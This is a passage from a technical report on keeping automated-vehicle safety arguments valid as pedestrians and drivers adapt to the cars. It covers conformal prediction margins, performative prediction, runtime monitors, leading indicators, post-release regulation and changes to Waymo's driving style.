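The gain κ is the most that people's paths can shift, in meters, when the developer changes the margin by one meter. The new margin appears on both sides because a larger margin changes the policy more and so needs a larger allowance. Solving for the smallest r′ that works gives two formulas, both for κ below 1:

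if q is at most r: r′ = (q + κ·r) / (1 + κ)

if q is larger than r: r′ = (q − κ·r) / (1 − κ)

If the old margin is 0.6 meters, the measured margin is 0.9 meters and κ is 0.2, the new margin is (0.9 − 0.12) / 0.8 = 0.975 meters. The margin has grown by 0.375 meters, so the allowance is 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075 meters, and adding this to the measured 0.9 gives 0.975. If the old margin is 0.9 meters and the developer measures 0.6, the new margin with the same κ is 0.65 meters, so she can reduce the margin, but not all the way to the measured value.

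The result depends heavily on κ. The table again uses an old margin of 0.6 meters and a measured margin of 0.9.

| κ | New margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (people ignore the car) | 0.9 m |
| 0.2 | 0.975 m |
| 0.5 | 1.2 m |
| 0.6 | 1.35 m |
| 0.9 | 3.6 m |

At κ = 1 or above, the allowance grows at least as fast as the margin, and no larger margin is ever enough.

Repeating the procedure produces a sequence of margins. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins settle on a final value if κ is below one third and each round has enough data. At κ = 0.2, the distance to the final margin at least halves in every round, apart from sampling error. At κ = 0.6, their bound on that distance triples in every round, so it does not show that the margins settle, though each one is still valid for its own round.

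The guarantee also requires that the car can find a route that respects the new margin. If it can't, the developer again has a car that does not move. The first margin has to be safe without any data, so they suggest choosing one large enough to be valid for any policy the car might follow. The statistical method therefore starts with a margin close to the worst case and reduces it step by step.

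### The simulations

In the first test, a simulated pedestrian walks slowly past a car. She moves away from it, and moves faster the closer it is. The car's prediction omits this reaction by design. Each round had 1,000 five-second encounters and a target of 90 percent. The test compared several ways to set the margin.

| How the margin is set | Encounters in which the pedestrian stayed within it |
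|---|---|
| Latest measurement plus the allowance | At the target throughout |
| Latest measurement without the allowance | Near zero in the early rounds, then recovered |
| First measurement, never repeated | Fell to near zero |
| Measured with pedestrians who ignore the car | Fell to near zero |

With the allowance, the margin started large, then shrank and settled at about 0.78. The two methods that never repeated the measurement had a margin of about 0.54, which was too small, although it let the car take a more direct route.

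The early failure of the unadjusted rule probably came from the cautious start. A car that keeps far away hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so she stays close to her predicted path and the measured errors are small. The unadjusted rule sets a small margin from those errors, the car passes closer, and she moves aside by more than the margin allows. The guarantee based on that margin is then no longer justified. This doesn't mean that the car hit her in nearly every encounter, since moving away from the car adds distance.

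A company would make the same mistake on real roads if it used data from cautious cars to justify driving closer to people.

In the second test, a drone flew among five others. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.6, above the limit of one third in their proof that the margin settles. The measured margin in the first round was about 1.31 meters, so the formula reduced the margin from 8 meters to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 meters. After five rounds, it was about 1 meter. The margin can therefore settle when κ is above the limit, but one simulation doesn't show that it generally will.

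The drone test is also a weak test of safety because no method led to a collision, with or without the allowance. The researchers explain that all the drones had been trained together to avoid collisions, so a change in one drone's policy had little effect on the others. People have had no such training with the car.

### Two assumptions that people may not meet

The method needs a β that holds for everyone, so a small change in how the car drives must never cause a large change in where a person goes. Pedestrians at the curb don't behave this way. In the experiments with a projected street, they either went first or waited. If a car slowing from 30 to 29 km/h makes one person cross instead of wait, she ends up several meters from where she would have been. Her β is then so large that κ exceeds 1 and the formulas give no usable margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow the developer to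 estimate β from data instead, but a sample could easily miss people who were close to switching between waiting and crossing.

The planner also chooses its sequence of commands at the start of each encounter and doesn't correct it if the pedestrian leaves her predicted path. Real automated cars replan continually, which should make them safer than the simulated car, but the proof doesn't cover policies that replan.

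### Policies that stay valid after people respond

In Binny and Dixit's method, the developer measures the errors, sets a new margin, lets the other road users respond, and repeats until the margin stops changing. At that fixed point, the data come from the policy the car is using, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. They prove that the process reaches a single fixed point if the product of two sensitivities is below 1: how strongly the other road users' behavior depends on the margin, and how strongly the margin depends on their behavior.

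The test used simulated vehicles that had to cross paths. With no margin around each vehicle's predicted position, two vehicles collided in 43 percent of runs. The table shows how often a vehicle's actual position was outside the margin.

| | Allowed | One-time calibration | Repeated calibration | Repeated, with the prediction software retrained each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
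| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the car far too cautious. It never collided, but it sometimes blocked itself and the other vehicle, and it reached its goal in 90.5 percent of runs instead of 96.5 to 97 percent. With three vehicles, all using margins, calibrating once produced margins that were far too optimistic. A developer therefore can't assume that an outdated margin will err toward caution.

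The fixed point was also not always stable. With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past their usual stopping point.

Their guarantee holds only once the margin has settled. In the three-vehicle test with retraining, positions fell outside the margin 71 percent of the time in the first round, 27 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, before reaching 7 percent. These early rounds harm nobody in a simulation, but on a street they would involve real people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' allowance is meant to cover each round. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) draw the same distinction in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* and extend the round-by-round approach to teams of robots. For example, a mission might require at least four out of five robots to stay within their error limits. Their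 robots all follow programmed rules, so the method does not have to deal with people.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the idea of a model that remains correct after people respond to it. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges her more interest, she becomes more likely to default.

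A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged after people have responded to it. A model can have one property without the other.

Suppose an effect has strength 0.2 when nobody acts on a prediction, and acting on a prediction of strength θ raises it to 0.2 + 0.2·θ. A model trained on the original data predicts 0.2. Once the model is in use, the effect is 0.24, so the developer retrains, which raises the effect to 0.248, and so on. The sequence approaches 0.25, which is stable. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, the optimal model for these numbers predicts 0.33. A stronger prediction makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the average error by more than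 the exaggeration increases it.

In traffic, a stable policy can likewise be a poor one. Suppose a car expects drivers to cut in, so it keeps a long distance to the car ahead, which makes cutting in easy. The expectation is correct, and new data will keep confirming it, but another policy might lead to fewer cut-ins. The developer therefore still has to calculate the risk per kilometer after the assumption stops changing.

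Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and sharply curved around its minimum, and if people's response is not too sensitive to changes in the model. They define sensitivity using the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that data points must move to turn one dataset into the other. The condition therefore allows a small change in the model to change a few people's behavior a great deal, as long as the average shift is small.

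A bound on the average shift fits pedestrians better than a bound on every individual, but it is less useful for setting safety margins. If an update makes 2 pedestrians in 100 walk 5 meters away from where the car expects them, the average shift is only 0.1 meters, yet a margin that covers 99 percent of pedestrians may have to grow by almost 5 meters. Binny and Dixit, whose proof also uses this average distance, argue that the margin changes only moderately under mild conditions. A developer should check whether those conditions hold when changes are rare but large.

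The theory makes no assumptions about what people gain. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, identifies this as the main difference from models in which people act on their own interests. The developer does not need to estimate the value of a crash or a saved second, which the laboratory games measured badly. But she learns nothing about how people would respond to a policy very different from those she has tried.

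### People who learn between encounters

All these theorems cover only reaction, in which the person's rule for responding stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues state that using the same model at two different times must produce the same data. In the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the pedestrian's next position depends on her current position, what the car is doing and a random term for her intentions, but not on any memory of earlier encounters. The simulated road users also followed fixed rules during each test.

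Adaptation breaks the method when people keep learning after the policy has stopped changing. The allowance is κ times the change in the margin, so it is zero once the margin has settled. If pedestrians spend six months learning that the car always stops, errors in predicting their behavior can grow even though the car hasn't changed and the allowance is still zero.

Measuring again would reveal the larger errors. If the developer measures every three months, the margin would be too small for at most about three months at a time. She could also add an allowance for learning until the next measurement. Let g be the most that the needed margin can grow per month through learning, and m the number of months:

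r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r| + g · m

With growth of 0.05 meters a month and measurements three months apart, the earlier values give a new margin of (0.9 + 0.15 − 0.12) / 0.8 = 1.16 meters instead of 0.975. None of these papers proves such a theorem, and the formula is only as accurate as the estimate of g, which the developer would have to make by following the same places for months. Learning also may not be gradual. A widely shared video of a car stopping for someone who jumped in front of it could change behavior within a day.

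Real encounters are also less independent than simulated ones. If a few residents account for half of the recorded crossings, 1,000 encounters may reflect only a few dozen people's habits, and the margin will fit those people better than it fits everyone else.

### Models of how people learn

A proof could cover learning directly if it contained a model of how people learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, propose such a model for people who operate a robot arm. They point out that models that treat the human and robot as players in a game can capture reactions, but that the person in such a model "may not have learned anything" over repeated encounters.

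In their model, a person has an internal picture of how the robot behaves, which they represent as a set of numbers θ. Each observation changes it:

θ at the next step = f(first θ, everything seen and done so far)

Nobody can observe θ directly, so instead of assuming a particular f, the researchers train a neural network to find the one that best explains people's actions. They then include θ in the robot's planning, so the robot can choose actions partly for what the person will learn from them.

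Twelve people supplied the training data, and ten others took part in the test. Each guided the arm around four targets with hand gestures, while software made the arm drift to one side. When the robot corrected people's commands to teach them, their steering was significantly closer to ideal than when they learned alone. At first, the robot exaggerated the drift so people would notice it. All participants had technical backgrounds, and each run lasted about a minute, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of months of experience on a street.

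To keep the calculation manageable, Tian and colleagues assume that the person does not think about what the robot might do. Their model therefore also leaves out the reasoning that matters most for exploitation, as when a driver cuts in because she expects the automated car to brake.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to safety analysis. It treats a robot's learning about a person's goals or preferences as a system in which new data move the robot from one estimate to the next. The tools that calculate which positions a car can reach can then calculate which estimates the robot can reach, and the shortest and longest times it could take to reach them.

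In principle, a developer could apply the same analysis to the pedestrian and ask how many encounters she would need before she could believe it is safe to step out. The answer would depend almost entirely on the learning rule. If she starts with no opinion and learns only from her own encounters by the standard rules of probability, then after n encounters in which the car stopped, she puts the chance that it fails next time at 1 in n + 2. After 30 encounters, that is 1 in 32. To reach the illustrative break-even point for crossing, one failure in a million, she would need almost a million encounters. Anyone who changes her habits within weeks must be learning in some other way, such as from friends, or be less worried about a collision than the calculation assumes.

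*Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) describes a robot that keeps updating its model of a person as they interact, because it "can only stay safe with respect to its own model of the human". The robot also tries out actions to improve that model, within limits set by a safety controller. The results suggest that this can enlarge the set of situations it can safely enter. Frequent updating would help a car keep up with people who are learning. But a car that varies its driving to find out how pedestrians respond also shows them more of how it responds, which may change the habits it is trying to measure.

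## Checking the assumption in service and acting when it fails

A safety margin accounts for people's behavior only as it was when the developer last measured it. After release, she has to keep checking whether people still behave as the proof assumes, and she should decide beforehand what to do if they don't.

### A monitor inside the car

A runtime monitor is software that checks an assumption while the system is operating. Sokolsky and colleagues add one to the assume-guarantee contract A ⇒ G, which then becomes

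(A ⇒ G) and (¬A ⇒ alarm)

When a driver cuts in front of the car, either she leaves at least the assumed distance and the proof applies, or the car raises an alarm. After an alarm, the car could brake harder than usual and save a recording.

A monitor can check only the data that the software before it passes on. Sokolsky and colleagues show this with a program that calculates distance traveled. One version reads its input line by line. If the line breaks disappear, it treats the whole stream as one line, uses only the first point and gives a wrong result without raising an alarm. Similarly, if a car's tracking software ignored any object it had detected for less than half a second, the monitor might never receive data about the most sudden cut-ins.

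A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless violation. A driver who cuts in 4 meters ahead while pulling away quickly violates a 5-meter assumption without endangering anyone. Sokolsky and colleagues would like a monitor to raise an alarm only when a violation matters, but they find it hard to characterize which violations do.

In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Graebener, Incer and Murray label each contract ACTIVE if both its assumption and its guarantee hold, FAIL if the assumption holds but the guarantee doesn't, and IDLE if the assumption fails. They use these labels to find the component that caused a system failure, and they rule out any component whose contract is IDLE. For assumptions about people, the IDLE labels deserve the most attention because, even though no component is at fault in those encounters, the proof covers less of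 what the car does if their share grows.

### Weakening the guarantee in a planned way

An alarm is more useful if the car can still guarantee something after the assumption fails. *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, 2024) extends the contract of assumption A and guarantee G to (A, G, ω), where the weakening operator ω limits how much of the guarantee the component may give up for a violation of a given size. If ω is zero for some violation, the component must keep its full guarantee, and if ω is infinite, it need not guarantee anything, as in an ordinary contract whose assumption has failed.

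Their example is a cruise control that receives data about the car ahead over a network. The contract assumes a delay of at most 100 milliseconds. It guarantees a time to collision of at least 3 seconds and a gap that keeps returning to 20 meters or less. If the delay rises to 500 milliseconds, 400 over the limit, the software calculates that the gap has to grow by 2 meters. The larger gap weakens the guarantee about traffic flow but preserves the one about safety.

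In simulation, the adjusted car never hit the car ahead, while the unadjusted car hit it in one test and came close in another. But the longer the delay, the more often the software found no solution. When that happened, it went back to the original gap, so the car behaved least cautiously when the assumption was furthest from the truth. A real system should fall back to its most cautious setting.

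The assumption that fails in this work is about a network, but a developer could write such a contract for people too. In the earlier cut-in at 52 km/h, the automated car responds in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver ahead brakes no harder than that, the automated car needs a gap of 7.2 meters to avoid a collision. With a shorter gap it may hit her car, but the developer can still prove a limit on how hard the impact would be.

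| Hardest braking by the driver who cuts in | Greatest speed difference if the cars collide |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 14 km/h |
| 9 m/s² | 20 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 25 km/h |

These figures assume that both cars travel at the same speed when the driver enters the lane. A guarantee that any collision will be slower than 25 km/h is much weaker than a guarantee of no collision, but it holds for drivers who have learned to leave almost no room.

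### What a monitor for one encounter misses

Suppose the share of cut-ins under 5 meters rises from 9.1 to 15 percent over a year. In 706 cut-ins, the monitor would raise 106 alarms instead of 64. Each alarm would look like those from the first day, because a driver who has always cut in closely leaves the same gap as one who has learned to. An assumption such as "less than 5 meters in no more than 10 percent of cut-ins" describes a population, so no single encounter can violate it.

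A monitor also misses any change that stays within its limit. If drivers who used to leave 12 meters when they cut in now leave 6, an alarm set at 5 meters does not go off, even though the margin has shrunk from 7 meters to 1. The developer should therefore record the gap in every cut-in, including those that raise no alarm, and compare the distributions across the fleet.

### Leading indicators

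Leading indicators are measurable signs, seen before an accident, that an assumption is failing. Industries with few accidents have looked for such signs for decades, often general ones such as the maintenance backlog. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* concludes that this search has made little progress, perhaps because no general indicators work well across an industry.

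*A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2015) derives the indicators from the assumptions behind a particular system's safety. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) summarize the method in four steps: identify what could go wrong, list the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop an indicator for each assumption, and plan what to do if it changes.

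Leveson recommends asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail, rather than how likely it is to fail, because estimates of likelihood are open to bias. It is clearly plausible that pedestrians will take advantage of a car, for example, so on her approach the developer should monitor for this, even though engineers who have never seen it happen may well consider it unlikely.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, has a similar tool called the safety performance indicator, which is a measurement and a threshold attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if no accident has happened. Koopman, the critic of RSS, helped write the standard. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* calls both UL 4600 and ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, "vehicle-centric"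 because they judge what the vehicle's own systems can do. Under UL 4600, a developer could choose only indicators of how well her sensors work, but she could also attach one to a claim about drivers.

Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, show how to set the threshold. They calculate how often each component may fail before the overall safety claim becomes false. In their example of automated factory vehicles, the control system could fail about 8.5 times as often as assumed before the claim became false. They store this limit in a contract that refers to the relevant part of the safety argument, so engineers know which part to revisit if a component fails more often than assumed.

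The same method works for people. In the earlier calculation of risk per kilometer, the safety argument could tolerate 0.1 short cut-ins per kilometer, and the fleet encountered 0.02 at release. Waiting until the rate reached 0.1 to act would be too late, because the claim would already be false. With a threshold of 0.04, the developer would have about eight months to act if the rate doubled every six months.

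### How much data a check needs

An indicator has to show a change soon enough to be useful. A common standard for a test is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To detect a rise in a share from p to q, the developer needs roughly

n = 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

encounters in each period. The table applies this to cut-ins of less than 10 meters, which made up 51.8 percent ahead of ordinary cars and 68.0 percent ahead of Waymo's.

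| Change to detect | Data needed |
|---|---|
| From 51.8 to 68.0 percent of cut-ins | About 140 cut-ins per period, or 13 hours of driving |
| From 51.8 to 55 percent of cut-ins | About 3,800 cut-ins per period, or 350 hours |
| A doubling of an event that happens once per million miles | Roughly nine million miles |

The hours are based on 11 cut-ins an hour for each car, as in the recordings. The last row applies when the developer already knows the old rate and is looking only for an increase. At the old rate she expects nine events in nine million miles, so she might treat 15 or more as a warning. She would see that many about 4 percent of the time if the rate had not changed, and 79 percent of the time if it had doubled. If she also has to measure the old rate, she needs about 23 million miles in each period.

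Judging by its published totals, Waymo drove about 11 million driverless miles a month from the start of 2025 to March 2026, so it could detect the doubling across its whole fleet within a month. But its cars had driven only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026, and a doubling there could have gone unnoticed. A company with 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need almost two years to detect the doubling, but those cars could record 3,800 cut-ins in a few days.

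Three complications increase these numbers:

- If the developer runs a 5 percent test every month, she has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Cutting the monthly chance to 0.4 percent brings the yearly chance back to about 5 percent, but each test then needs about three quarters more data.
- The same commuters appear repeatedly. If each driver contributes ten cut-ins and a tenth of the variation lies between drivers, the developer needs almost twice as many cut-ins.
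- Comparing each month only with the one before can hide a slow change. A rise of a quarter of a percentage point a month is too small to detect in one step but adds up to 3 points in a year. She should also compare every month with the measurements at release.

### What the rules require after release

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules on automated driving systems. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems for the whole life of the driving system and must continuously monitor and report how it performs on the road. One of the two documents that make up the rules is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to write into their own law before it binds anyone. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a safety case and monitoring after deployment among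 the regulation's requirements.

The other document, UN Regulation 185, covers vehicle approval and lets countries recognize each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in late 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 session that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark. An assumption about people would therefore appear mainly in the manufacturer's safety case, where an auditor could question it. The duty to report is narrower. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft that requires manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences".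 If cut-ins become shorter every month but the cars always brake in time, there may be no such occurrence to report.

The accompanying guidance covers other road users, but mainly their reactions. A British proposal from April 2026 clarifies that an automated vehicle may cause others to adjust their speed in normal traffic, for example when it joins a road, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, the European Commission proposed amendments on safety management and monitoring, including a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

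Other rules and standards also apply after release:

- The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report regularly on safety-relevant occurrences, and sooner if they have to correct a safety problem.
- ISO 21448 calls for monitoring in the field, so that manufacturers can find hazards they did not know about at release. It is a voluntary standard.
- In the United States, a standing order from the road safety agency has required companies to report crashes since 2021. An amendment in 2025 exempted some minor ones.
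- California requires companies to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and companies that test vehicles have also had to report how often a person took over.

None of these reporting duties specifically requires measuring changes in other people's behavior. ISO 21448 comes closest, because a new habit among drivers could count as a previously unknown hazard, but somebody has to notice it first. A regulator could fix this by requiring manufacturers to submit a few indicators each quarter, such as the distribution of cut-in gaps, along with the software version. The data would cost little to collect, though companies might object to revealing how their cars drive.

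### Restricting where and how the car drives

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the quickest response is to restrict the operating domain, the conditions in which the car may drive. If half of all short cut-ins happen on five streets, avoiding those streets halves the rate within a day. Passengers then have to take detours, and the company may lose its busiest routes.

It could also lower the car's speed. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the automated car avoids a collision as long as the gap is at least its speed times its response time. The table uses a response time of half a second.

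| Shortest gap that drivers leave | Highest safe speed | Time for a 5 km trip at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 meters | 58 km/h | 5 minutes |
| 5 meters | 36 km/h | 8 minutes |
| 4 meters | 29 km/h | 10 minutes |
| 3 meters | 22 km/h | 14 minutes |

A slow car gives drivers behind it a reason to overtake, and each one who does then has to move back in ahead of it. Cut-ins could therefore become more frequent even if the car handles each one better.

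### Widening the assumption

The developer can instead accept the new behavior, replace 5 meters with 4 in the contract, and verify the car again. The service doesn't have to be reduced if a better controller can cope with the shorter gap. At 52 km/h, the controller would have to respond in 0.28 seconds instead of 0.5. If the hardware can't do that, the car has to drive more cautiously. It would then give way even more readily to drivers who cut in because it gives way, and the developer might have to widen the assumption again a year later.

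The new proof also takes time, and until it is finished the company has to restrict the cars or run them without that part of its safety argument. If the policy changes, any statistical margin needs new measurements.

### Changing the driving style

A third response is to give people less reason to exploit the car. The car might hesitate less at intersections or leave less room for others to cut in, but both changes use up distance that the proof requires. With the earlier RSS values, the car must stay 24.1 meters behind the car ahead at 52 km/h. A headway of 1.5 seconds would discourage more drivers from cutting in, but it is only 21.6 meters at that speed.

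Waymo has changed its cars' driving style on a large scale. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, who says the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He says it must do this to expand in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars hesitate for less time, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly.

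Reporters also found drawbacks. electrive lists illegal U-turns, fast acceleration at pedestrian crossings and incomplete stops at stop signs. The host of KRWG's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes. Breaking traffic rules can also undermine a guarantee such as the one in RSS, that the car is never responsible for a collision.

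Waymo's stated reason for the change is the flow of traffic. None of these reports describes the change as a response to people who had learned to take advantage of the cars, and none measures whether people behaved differently afterwards. Another Waymo manager, Margines, argued that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports his claim that the change has made the cars safer, but notes that SFist has not seen the data. Waymo's later crash figures include months of driving in the new style and still compare well with those of human drivers, but the effect of the new style can't be isolated from them.

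A safety argument may be most vulnerable in the days after an update, because software can reach a whole fleet quickly while people need weeks to adjust their habits. The Wall Street Journal describes a man in a crosswalk who was surprised when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. He concluded that the company had made the cars more aggressive. Suppose a resident has learned from the older software that the car waits until she reaches the curb. If she drops her keys after the update and turns back for them, she is relying on behavior the car no longer has.

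The developer should therefore introduce a new style in a few neighborhoods and measure how people behave there before extending it. She also has to update the template's entry for the policy and measure the share of short cut-ins again.

People can still exploit the cars despite the change in driving style. SFist reported in March 2026 that the cars are still very cautious near crosswalks and do not move when a person stands too close. In one case, a man punched the windows of a Waymo for about six minutes with three passengers inside, and the car drove off once he had stepped far enough away. Letting the car push past an attacker would stop this tactic from working, but the car might injure him or a bystander. Such a policy would need its own proof, which would have to show that the car can tell an attacker from a child standing in the way.

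### Informing and policing the public

The company can also try to change people's behavior directly, for example by explaining that its cars need a longer distance to stop in the rain or by putting up signs along a new route. This costs little and may help pedestrians who expect too much of the cars. But telling people that the cars can't always stop also reminds them that the cars usually do, and the message mostly reaches those who are paying attention.

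Policing has a stronger effect on people who do not care. The cars' cameras could supply the evidence, and one passenger whose Waymo was surrounded by five people on e-bikes told reporters that he felt safer because the cameras were recording. But the taxi fleet would then be used to surveil everyone on the street. If only automated cars record violations, drivers may learn to behave well around them and to cut in closely on other cars. The company's indicators would then improve while the risk moved to other people.

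### Influence that fades

Several of these responses rely on people continuing to react as they did at first. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated driving in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. The automated car tried to slow down a human driver, for instance by merging ahead of her. It chose its actions with a common method from game theory, in which the car moves first and predicts that the driver will respond in the way that is best for her. The method uses a fixed model of the driver and treats every encounter as a new game.

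Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Everyone had 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions.

The car influenced people at first, but by the end the online participants passed it significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout they had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In all three settings, the ten drivers got further in their last encounters than in their first. Some had learned to anticipate the car's move and avoid it.

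The drivers adapted within a single session. They had practiced alone until they reached expert scores, so better control of the simulator probably explains little of the change. But nobody drove the 36 encounters beside an ordinary car for comparison, and the drivers risked only points. On a real road, people might be slower to stop yielding to a car that merges ahead of them. They would also have far more than 12 encounters.

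### A car that plans for learning

Sagheb and colleagues propose that the car should reason about how the driver changes. Their model has two hidden quantities. The first, z, is the driver's current strategy, such as defensive or aggressive driving. The second, φ, describes how she revises that strategy after seeing what the car does. In simplified form:

her action = π(situation, z)

next z = g(situation, both actions, z, φ)

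next φ = h(situation, both actions, φ)

In the terms used earlier, z determines her present rule r, and φ determines how r becomes r′. The car can't observe z or φ, so it keeps probabilities for them and updates these as it watches her drive. It then chooses actions for their effect over the whole series of encounters, including how they will change her strategy.

The exact calculation is often too slow, so the researchers tested a simplified version on a drone that had to cross a room while people walked through its path. Eleven people met each of two drones 25 times. One drone always gave way at the same distance. The other received a reward for keeping people uncertain about its goal, and in practice switched at random between giving way early and late. The unpredictable drone spent much less time backing up. With the predictable one, people seemed to insist on going first more often as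 they got to know it, though the increase could have been due to chance.

In the driving test, 20 people had 180 encounters each, 60 with each of three cars. One car used the fixed model, another added random noise to the same method, and the third planned for learning with something close to the full calculation. All three slowed people down at the start, but only the third still did so after 30 encounters in a setting. It had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

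Participants found the third car harder to predict than the other two. This is a problem for a safety argument because other road users can only keep out of the way of a car whose movements they can anticipate, and Waymo argued for assertive driving because it makes the cars more predictable. Varying the distance at which a car gives way also resembles occasionally refusing to yield, and the proof would have to cover the shortest distance the car might choose.

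In these tests, the car was rewarded for holding people up, which no regulator would accept as a goal. A developer could instead reward it when drivers leave at least 5 meters as they cut in, so that the car helps keep its own assumption true. This version is untested, and people might still object to a car that secretly trains them.

The tests paired one robot with one person at a time, and Sagheb and colleagues say it is not yet clear how the method will work with several people. On a street, the car would have to either recognize each driver and remember what that driver had learned, or treat everybody as an average driver.
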